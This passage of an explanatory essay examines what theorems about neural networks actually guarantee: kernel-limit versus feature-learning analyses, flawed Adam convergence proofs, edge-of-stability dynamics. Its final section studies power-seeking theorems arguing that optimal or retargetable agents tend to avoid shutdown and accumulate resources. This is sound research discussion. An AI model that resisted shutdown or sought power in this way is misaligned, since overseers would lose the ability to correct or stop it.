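A fixed kernel made it possible to prove that training succeeds. Du and colleagues showed that if no two training inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero exponentially fast, with high probability over the random initialization. Earlier proofs often relied on unrealistic assumptions about the data, such as Gaussian inputs.

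The width needed to count as "wide enough" grows as $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training data, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$, and dividing by $\lambda_0^4\delta^3$ makes the number larger still. Du and colleagues used the simplest available inequalities and expected that sharper ones would reduce the required width.

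The theorem also holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so it explains Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can fit random labels. But it can't be used to tell a network that has learned from one that has memorized. Because their experiment came first, few readers in 2018 doubted that gradient descent could reach zero training loss, so $p$ in the earlier formula was already close to 1. The theorem's main contribution was to explain that wide networks train well because their weights stay near their starting values.

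In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide but finite network, when fully trained, gives nearly the same output as kernel regression on any given test input. They concluded that researchers can study how such networks generalize by studying the kernel alone.

Jacot and colleagues' experiments gave some reason to think ordinary widths might suffice. In a four-layer network with 10,000 units per layer, the kernel hardly changed over 200 training steps, though with 500 units it grew noticeably. When they trained networks on four points of a circle, the outputs came close to the predicted distribution even with 50 units per layer. But four points is a very small training set, and the width the theorems require grows with the number of examples.

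### Laziness depends on scale

A model can behave like its linearization without being wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called it "lazy training" when a model does so throughout training. They showed that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the parameters need to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the same change in output, and the linear approximation is accurate over that distance. Infinitely wide networks are lazy because the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum implicitly has the same effect as a large $\alpha$.

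This let Chizat and colleagues test whether lazy training helps a network. They trained a VGG-11 classifier on CIFAR-10 with values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped as $\alpha$ grew and then leveled off. In a second experiment, they widened the networks and compared normal with lazy training. A wide VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training, while a wide ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%.

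Kernels are less weak than these gaps suggest. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images right, because the linearized problem is badly conditioned and gradient descent progresses very slowly on some parts of it. A different linear method, built on random features, had reached 84.2%. The experiment does show that the standard networks were not lazy, so a proof that relies on laziness can't explain their success.

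### Networks against their own kernels

Arora and colleagues avoided the optimization problem by computing the infinite-width kernel exactly and solving the regression directly. They compared convolutional networks with the corresponding kernels on CIFAR-10, with and without global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
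|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The infinite-width limit is a decent guide to whether to use pooling but a bad guide to how many layers to use. At 11 layers, pooling raises accuracy by 11.5 points for the kernel and 13.4 for the network, so someone who had computed only the kernels would have correctly recommended it. But without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers adds more than 15 points to the network's accuracy and nothing to the kernel's.

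*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) also found that whether the kernel or the finite network was more accurate depended on the architecture. For fully connected networks, the kernel reached 58.05% accuracy and the finite network 47.82%. Much of that difference came from the randomness of the starting weights, since averaging the outputs of 64 networks eliminated it. For convolutional networks with pooling, the finite network was more accurate, at 80.26% against the kernel's 76.97%.

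Those comparisons used small learning rates and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), because the theory requires both. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained with ordinary practices no longer match the kernel. In one convolutional network without pooling, adding weight decay and stopping training early raised accuracy from 60.73% to 75.85%, above the kernel's 66.78%.

Whether the kernel or the finite network performs better also depends on the amount of training data. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a 14-layer kernel reached 36.57% accuracy with 320 training images, compared with 33.15% for a 34-layer ResNet. With 1,280 images, the ResNet could outperform the kernel.

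Whether a network or its infinite-width kernel is more accurate can depend on the architecture and the size of the dataset, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast the error of each falls as data grows. On their main task, telling dogs from horses in synthetic pictures, the network's test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.307}$ and the kernel's in proportion to $n^{-0.213}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data cuts the network's error by about half and the kernel's by about 39%, so the network's advantage keeps growing.

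To make the comparison fair to the kernel, Vyas and colleagues used the scaling, squared-error loss and small learning rates under which network and kernel must agree at infinite width. The network kept its advantage over the kernel at widths of 16 and 1,024, and when they cut the learning rate by a further factor of ten.

If the theorem is true, a network must perform like its kernel once it is wide enough. Here the kernel performed worse, so widening the network must eventually increase its error. Vyas and colleagues tested this by widening a network while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Its error first fell, then rose toward the kernel's. The effect was clearest in a second task, with 1,000 images of house numbers and widths up to 4,096. The networks do approach the limit, but only at widths far beyond the useful ones. The equivalence requires the width to be much larger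 than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

These are both two-class image tasks, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the same holds for every dataset. But one such case is enough to refute the general claim that the kernel captures how networks generalize.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The usual explanation for the gap is feature learning. Theorists disagree about its exact definition, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum that everyone accepts: the hidden-layer activations on a given input must change during training.

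In the kernel limit, a network doesn't learn new internal features. As the network gets wider, the change in each hidden unit's activation during training shrinks to zero. Training the lower layers still affects the output, because many tiny changes add up, but the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, stays fixed. Suppose two photographs are similar under the kernel of the random starting network because both have a green background. Training on animal labels can adjust the outputs, but it can't make the photographs less similar under the kernel.

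*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) illustrates the lack of feature learning in the kernel limit with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word so that related words end up close together. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, cities and states separated into two groups. If real networks behaved as they do in the kernel limit, pretraining would be pointless, because the features it produced would be no better than random ones. For the same reason, a theorem that assumes this limit can't support a safety paper's claims about what a model represents internally.

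In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured when the kernel changes. They trained a ResNet-20 normally for some number of epochs (passes through the training data), then switched to its linearization and trained that to the end. Switching after three or four epochs instead of at the start reduced the final error by at least a factor of three. When they switched after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the linearized network did about as well as one trained normally throughout.

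Real training usually uses large steps, which might explain why it did better than the linearized network. Fort and colleagues tested this by comparing the linearized network with normal training at a very low learning rate. Normal training still did better if they switched to the linearized network in the first few epochs, but not if they switched later. Linearization therefore fails mainly at the beginning, while the network is acquiring its features, and afterwards describes training with small steps fairly well.

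### A different infinite-width limit

This shows that one way of taking the infinite-width limit is a bad idealization for some purposes, but not that infinite width itself is.

If the earlier two-layer network with 10,000 units uses the factor $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, moving each unit's weights by 0.01 changes the output by only 0.000001 per unit, or 0.01 in total. To change the output by 1, each unit has to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting weights. If the learning rate grows to match the width, the units keep moving by that much however wide the network becomes. Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors on an artificial task, imitating a small network with three hidden units. As they added units, the test error grew under $1/\sqrt m$ and stayed near zero under $1/m$.

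Yang and Hu extended this to deep networks. They considered every scheme in which the size of the starting weights, a multiplier on each layer and the learning rate all scale as powers of the width $n$. Some schemes blow up as the network widens, and in others the output never changes. They proved that each of the remaining schemes has an infinite-width limit, and that this limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The standard scheme, the default in common software, belongs to the kernel group. (Networks of ordinary width still learn features under it, because they are far from the limit.)

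Their alternative is the maximal-update parametrization, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging. Its initialization differs from the kernel scheme's only in the output layer, whose weights have size $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but the relative learning rates of the layers also differ. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) points out that under an earlier proposal for such a scheme, networks with more than four layers start at a point where the gradient is zero in the infinite-width limit. The paper studies convergence under μP, whereas the kernel theorems answered the convergence question only for lazy networks.

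Yang and Hu's theory makes testable predictions about finite networks. As the width $n$ grows, the largest learning rate at which training stays stable should shrink in proportion to $1/n$ under the standard scheme and stay constant under μP. They trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at several widths and found both patterns. They also computed the μP limit exactly for Word2Vec and for a task of recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both, the infinite-width network did better than the kernel and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they got wider.

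If the best learning rate doesn't depend on width, a developer can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues list this transfer of training settings among the ways theory already helps practitioners. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate will transfer, since the largest stable learning rate need not be the best one, and Yang and Hu's results assume that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. But a developer can easily test for transfer by tuning the learning rate at three or four small widths and checking whether the best value changes.

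### Where linearization may still hold

Researchers have also returned to kernels to study fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model a little more on a specific task. Simon and colleagues cite work by Malladi and colleagues from 2023, and by Ren and Sutherland from 2025, as evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear. This fits what Fort and colleagues saw in image classifiers. A pretrained model already has useful features, so the phase in which linearization fails may be over when fine-tuning begins.

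The kernel here comes from the gradients of a trained network, unlike the one in Jacot and colleagues' theorem, and no infinite-width limit guarantees that it stays fixed. Another reason for caution is that Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on a fixed number of examples and found that the kernels' error still fell more slowly with additional data than the networks' own error did. A short fine-tuning run on a small dataset is a better candidate for linearization than a long run on a large one.

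The question matters for data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a given output. A safety researcher might use it to trace a harmful answer back to its source. Kernel regression allows an exact solution because the output is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weight on label $y_j$ is $\sum_i K(x,x_i)(H^{-1})_{ij}$, which is how much the output would change if that label rose by 1. In a real network, the same calculation is only as accurate as the linear approximation behind it. Researchers can test it by changing or removing some training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual change in the output with the predicted one. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that an attribution method should take its gradients from the trained network, since the kernel at random initialization lacks the features that produced the output.

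### Telling the two limits apart

The kernel limit and the μP limit both rest on valid proofs about the same kind of network as its width goes to infinity. The proofs don't show which limit resembles a network of ordinary size, but experiments at several widths do. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, wider networks eventually got worse as they approached the kernel limit, whereas in Yang and Hu's, they got better as they approached the feature-learning limit, and the predicted learning rates held at every width tried.

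A reader who finds a theorem about infinitely wide networks in a safety paper can ask for the same kind of plot, with the quantity in the theorem's conclusion measured at three or more widths, including the width relevant to the paper's claims. The plot has to show that particular quantity, because a match on the benefit of pooling would have given false confidence about the benefit of depth.

Yang and Hu's result that an infinite-width limit can't be both a kernel limit and a feature-learning limit also means that "we assume infinite width" is an incomplete assumption. The reader can't tell whether the idealized network learns features unless the paper also specifies how the weights and learning rates scale with width.

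## Convergence proofs for Adam and gradient descent

The kernel theorems guarantee successful training only for extremely wide networks. Optimization theory has convergence theorems that don't depend on width. Under assumptions about the loss and the step size, they guarantee that the optimizer approaches the best parameters, or at least a point where the gradient is zero. Two of the best known have different problems. The original proof for Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, was wrong, yet Adam works well. The textbook proof for gradient descent is valid, but networks still learn when ordinary training violates its main assumption.

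### Adam and its original theorem

Adam gives each parameter its own step size. If the gradient for a parameter at step $t$ is $g_t$, Adam updates two running averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

and then moves the parameter by $-\alpha_t m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how quickly old gradients fade. With the usual default of $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

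Kingma and Ba (2014) analyzed Adam in a setting called online convex optimization. At each step, the optimizer picks a value $x$ and then incurs a loss from a new convex (bowl-shaped or straight) function. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed $x$. According to their theorem, Adam's average regret shrinks to zero at a rate comparable to the best known.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) identified the mistake in Adam's original convergence proof. The proof requires that the effective step size, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never increase. But $v_t$ falls as a large gradient fades from the moving average, so the effective step size can grow.

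### A problem on which Adam fails

Their counterexample has a single parameter $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss cycles through $Cx$, $-x$ and $-x$, with $C$ greater than 2. These losses add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best value of $x$ is −1. Adam runs with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$.

If $C = 3$, then $\beta_2 = 0.1$, and $v_t$ settles into a cycle of about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. Dividing each gradient by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives moves of −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97, in units of $\alpha_t$. Adam therefore drifts 0.68 in the wrong direction every three steps and ends up at +1, the worst available point. Plain gradient descent moves by −3, +1 and +1, a net move of −1 in the right direction. Adam fails because it divides the large gradient by roughly its own size, so that gradient produces a move hardly larger than a small gradient does.

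Nobody trains networks with $\beta_2 = 0.1$, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. Adam again went to +1 in a simulation with the realistic settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, where the loss was $1010x$ once every 101 steps and $-10x$ otherwise.

Their repaired method, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. In the example with $C = 3$, that maximum stays near 8.21, so the moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and $x$ drifts toward −1.

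The proof for AMSGrad turned out to be flawed too. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, noticed that it replaced a changing value of $\beta_1$ with its upper limit throughout a sum, which is safe only if no term is negative. They computed the first two terms for the $1010x$ problem, and the second was negative. Adam's original proof and three other papers contained the same slip. Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days after Tran and Le's paper appeared, and the correction cost only a constant factor in the bound. (Automated checking of published proofs can now catch errors like these.)

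### Adam and AMSGrad in practice

In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, AMSGrad did better than Adam at classifying handwritten digits with a linear model, and considerably better with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A larger study, *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020), compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems, using more than 50,000 training runs. No optimizer was best on every problem, and the newer ones did not consistently beat Adam. AMSGrad's default settings did badly against tuned competitors, though other defaults might have done better. Developers kept using Adam, including for the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models.

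So refuting the theorem made little practical difference, as the earlier formula predicts. The theorem assumes convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex. A reader who knew that should have given the bridging premise a credence close to zero, so the theorem carried almost no evidential weight even before it was refuted.

### What later theory recovered

Reddi and colleagues' counterexample is valid, yet the common settings it covers work well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, attribute this mismatch to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix the settings and then construct a problem that defeats them, whereas a developer starts with a problem and then looks for settings that work. Even if every setting fails on some problem, each problem may still have a setting that works.

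Zhang, Li and colleagues proved a result of the second kind without assuming convexity. If $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, Adam approaches points where the gradient is zero, or at least gets near them. They also proved that for small $\beta_2$, Adam diverges to infinity on some problems.

The theorem requires $\beta_2$ to be far closer to 1 than the values developers use. If the dataset is divided into $n$ batches, $1-\beta_2$ must be smaller than a constant times $(1-\beta_1^n)/n^5$. With 1,000 batches, the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$ meets this condition only if the constant is at least a trillion. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is necessary, but the theorem as stated does not guarantee that ordinary training runs converge.

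The proof's qualitative prediction has been more accurate. The threshold rises with the number of batches, so smaller batches should need a larger $\beta_2$. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite other researchers' measurements on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, where the best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 at 2,048. This is decent evidence that the proof identifies something real about Adam, even though the threshold's numerical value is useless.

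Some other convergence proofs for Adam assume that gradients stay bounded, which assumes away the divergence that the theorem is supposed to rule out. Others give bounds proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. With the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, those bounds contain a factor of 100 million. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) covers losses with kinks, but one of its guaranteed rates is, at best, about $T^{-0.15}$ after $T$ steps, so halving that bound takes about 90 times as many steps.

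### Checking a guarantee for Adam

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model with Adam to refuse dangerous requests and cite a convergence theorem as a reason to expect success. Even if all the assumptions hold, a typical theorem for nonconvex losses guarantees only that the gradient of the loss becomes small. The model can still answer dangerous requests when the gradient is small, so the researchers still need to measure the refusal rate.

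The counterexample suggests looking for rare batches whose large gradients point the right way while the common batches push weakly in the other direction. A training mixture with few refusal examples might fit this pattern. Researchers can record the gradient size for batches with and without those examples, which takes almost no extra compute because training already computes the gradients. They can then repeat a small run with two or three values of $\beta_2$, or with AMSGrad. If the refusal rate barely changes, this failure is probably not occurring. The choice of optimizer is worth checking anyway, because some safety findings depend on it, including subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

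### The textbook theorem for gradient descent

The standard guarantee for gradient descent assumes that the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number $L$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the loss by at most

$$-\eta\left(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\right)\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

The first part is the improvement the slope alone would give, and $\eta L/2$ is the largest fraction of that improvement that curvature can take away. If $L$ is below $2/\eta$, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

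On the one-dimensional bowl from earlier, a step size of 0.01 puts the threshold at a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.9, so after 50 steps the distance has shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting value. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows about 117-fold over the same number of steps.

In a network, the corresponding quantity is the largest curvature in any direction at the current parameters (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Optimization researchers call it the sharpness. It is related to the sharpness measure that Jiang and colleagues tested, but not identical to it.

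In the experiments described earlier, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness climb to $2/\eta$ and hover there while the loss fell unevenly. They found this pattern, which they named the edge of stability, in eleven small architectures, each trained with two different losses, and then in a Transformer trained on text and three standard image classifiers. The natural explanation for why gradient descent works, that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, therefore does not fit these experiments.

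Lowering the step size in the middle of a run raised the threshold from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. So the step size determines the sharpness, whereas in the textbook account sharpness is a fixed property of the loss and the developer chooses a step size to suit it.

A developer could make the theorem's assumption true by taking tiny steps, but training would then take many more of them. For the VGG image classifier, whose sharpness would peak at 2227.6, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took at a step size of 0.16.

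### Why training doesn't blow up

The bowl model leaves out the fact that curvature changes from place to place. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) derives a feedback loop from this, and a simple loss with two parameters shows how the loop works:

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12 yx^2 - \varepsilon y.$$

This is a valley along the line $x=0$. The curvature across the valley is $y$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ gives the valley floor a gentle downward slope toward larger $y$. Gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta y$ at each step and adds $\eta(\varepsilon - x^2/2)$ to $y$.

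While $x$ is tiny, $y$ slowly increases and the valley gets sharper. Once $y$ passes $2/\eta$, $x$ oscillates across the valley with growing amplitude, as the bowl model predicts. When the oscillations are large enough that $x^2$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$, they make $y$ decrease, which moves the parameters back to where the valley is wider. After $y$ drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again.

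In a real network, the same push comes from the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. An oscillation of size $x$ along the sharpest direction adds $\tfrac12 x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient, where $S$ is the sharpness, so each step also reduces the sharpness a little. Textbook analyses usually stop at second order and so omit this term.

### Central flows

The individual oscillations are often chaotic, especially when several directions reach the threshold together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the average path. With one direction at the threshold, their equation is

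$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. They obtain $\sigma^2$ by solving for the value that holds the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$. In the two-parameter valley, this gives $\sigma^2 = 2\varepsilon$, the value of $x^2$ at which $y$ stops changing.

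The derivation is informal and relies on the experimental finding that sharpness stays at the threshold. But $\sigma^2$ isn't fitted to the oscillations, so comparing the two is a real test of the formula. For a Vision Transformer (an image model) trained on part of CIFAR-10, the formula closely matched the measured size of the oscillations. The predicted parameters also stayed close to the actual ones, while gradient flow drifted far away. Cohen, Damian and colleagues got similar agreement for other architectures and for RMSProp, which is Adam without the average $m_t$. Their tests used fairly small networks and computed each gradient on the whole dataset, and the predictions became less accurate at large step sizes.

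Several papers in 2026 refined the model. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative that closely tracks gradient descent on a small test problem where the central flow takes a different path. The central flow also holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, whereas in real training the sharpness first overshoots that value. Marion's Edge Flow reproduces the overshoot, though its oscillations don't exactly match the real ones. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) brings the central flow, Rod Flow and a third model, the edge coupling, into one framework.

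The central flow still has no general proof. Taking the step size to zero doesn't yield one, because the threshold $2/\eta$ then goes to infinity and training never reaches it. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, instead takes a limit in which the valley gets ever steeper compared with the slope of its floor, and the central flow is the leading term. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong evidence, and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial cases.

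This unproved equation deserves more weight than the textbook theorem as evidence of what gradient descent does to a real network. Its numerical predictions could have failed, but they held on networks that violate the theorem's assumption. Simon and colleagues generally prefer accurate predictions of typical behavior, like these, to rigorous worst-case bounds.

### Checking a guarantee for gradient descent

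A safety paper that cites the textbook theorem should report the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Computing the whole Hessian is impractical for a large model, but researchers can estimate this eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations, and a few dozen are often enough. The comparison with $2/\eta$ applies only to plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, raises the threshold. At a step size of 0.01, standard momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 raises it from 200 to 380. For Adam, researchers have to rescale the curvature by each parameter's step size. No simple threshold is known for training with small random batches.

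Another test takes even less compute and works for any optimizer. Researchers can compute the loss on a fixed set of training examples before and after a sample of individual steps. If the loss sometimes rises, any theorem that guarantees a decrease at every step does not apply to the run.

A failed check matters little if the paper claims only that training reaches a low loss, because the loss curve supports that without a theorem. It matters more if the paper makes a claim about which solution training reaches. For example, a paper might use gradient flow to argue that fine-tuning ends at the solution nearest the original model and so preserves its safety training. But at the edge of stability, gradient descent leaves the path of gradient flow and moves toward flatter regions, so it may end at a different solution even though the loss falls as predicted. Researchers can test this on a small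 model by repeating the run with a much smaller step size and comparing how the two resulting models behave.

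## Theorems that optimal agents seek power

The best-known theorems about power-seeking describe an agent that already pursues its reward perfectly, whereas optimization theorems describe what happens during training. The power-seeking theorems concern instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro argued for this idea informally in 2008, as did Nick Bostrom in 2012 (recounted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to fetch coffee will both fail if someone switches them off, so both have a reason to avoid shutdown. Skeptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, replied that a machine need not have the survival instincts that evolution gave humans.

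*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) gave the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do across many different reward functions. It proved that in many environments, staying active is optimal for most reward functions, even without a survival instinct. But "most" has an unusual meaning in these theorems, and the interpretation of the result depends heavily on it.

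### Counting reward functions

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy achieves the largest possible expected discounted total reward from every starting state.

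Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can pick one end state and stay there forever. With $\gamma$ near 1, its power is the expected value of the highest reward among the available end states, which is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

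Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue and then choose between two end states, A and B. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so delays don't matter.

| Shutdown | A | B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go on to A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go on to B |
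| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go on to A |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go on to B |

Shutdown is optimal in two of the six cases. The proofs generalize this count. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's produces a reward function under which the agent goes on. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many permutations favor going on as favor shutdown.

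In the theorems, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations of its rewards among states favor the claim as oppose it. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. The definition also gives every permutation equal weight, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

### The theorems and the conjecture

The first result concerns keeping options open. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every future available after the second action is also available after the first. Then the first action is optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate. Under a similar condition, a state with more options has more power for most reward functions.

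The condition is hard to meet because the timing has to match as well. It fails in the example above because shutdown takes effect one step sooner than A or B. If the agent discounts so heavily that one step of delay more than halves a reward, and the step in between earns nothing, shutdown is optimal whenever its reward is 10 or 5. This happens in four of the six cases, which reverses the conclusion.

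Their main theorem avoids this problem by considering only average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, separate set, then under a further condition on the remaining outcomes, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so when other lasting outcomes are available, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. In Pac-Man, a player who survives the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of final screens instead of the single one that follows from running into it.

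Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They then conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

Optimal agents sometimes pass up power, so the theorems are not true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three end states and another leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only when the end state that only it reaches is the best, which happens a third of the time.

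### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually see only part of their environment, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over. One of their own examples shows how an agent's limits can reverse which of two states gives it more power. The first state leads to two end states. The second leads to three, but two of those each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more power in the second state (3/4 versus 2/3). An agent that will never find the two rare actions effectively has only one end state available there, so it has more power in the first state (2/3 versus 1/2).

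*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting the parameter reliably switches its choice from the first set to the second. If $n$ different permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least $n$ times as many permuted parameters make the procedure favor the second set as make it favor the first. In the shutdown example, shutdown's reward can be swapped with either A's or B's, so $n$ is 2. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli use this result to raise the guarantee in the earlier paper's main example from half of all permutations to three-quarters.

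The result also covers agents that don't want power in any ordinary sense. An agent that *minimizes* its reward avoids shutdown in four of the six cases, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only two. An agent that ignores rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random avoids shutdown two-thirds of the time. The theorem works by counting outcomes, and the agent stays active in two of the three.

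The count therefore depends on what the permutations rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with five possible first moves. If a procedure can be retargeted across moves, at least four times as many parameter settings favor one of the other four moves as favor climbing down. If the player dies unless it climbs down, retargeting across moves predicts death, while retargeting across final outcomes predicts survival. The bridging premise must include the claim that changing the reward redirects a trained agent from one final outcome to another.

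That claim is sometimes false. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards in other rooms could not have redirected it there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since developers can use a good method for many tasks. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by swapping rewards and retraining. But developers don't choose among reward permutations at random, and a method that responds well to its reward also responds well to the rewards they choose.

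### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to account for training. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. Suppose the agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or continue, and can't reach any state it visited in training. Training did not constrain the rewards of the states it can now reach, so permuting those rewards gives another reward function in the set.

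In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states makes continuing optimal. With $n$ such states there are $n$ swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or 99% if there are 99 states.

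Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent discounts the future very little.
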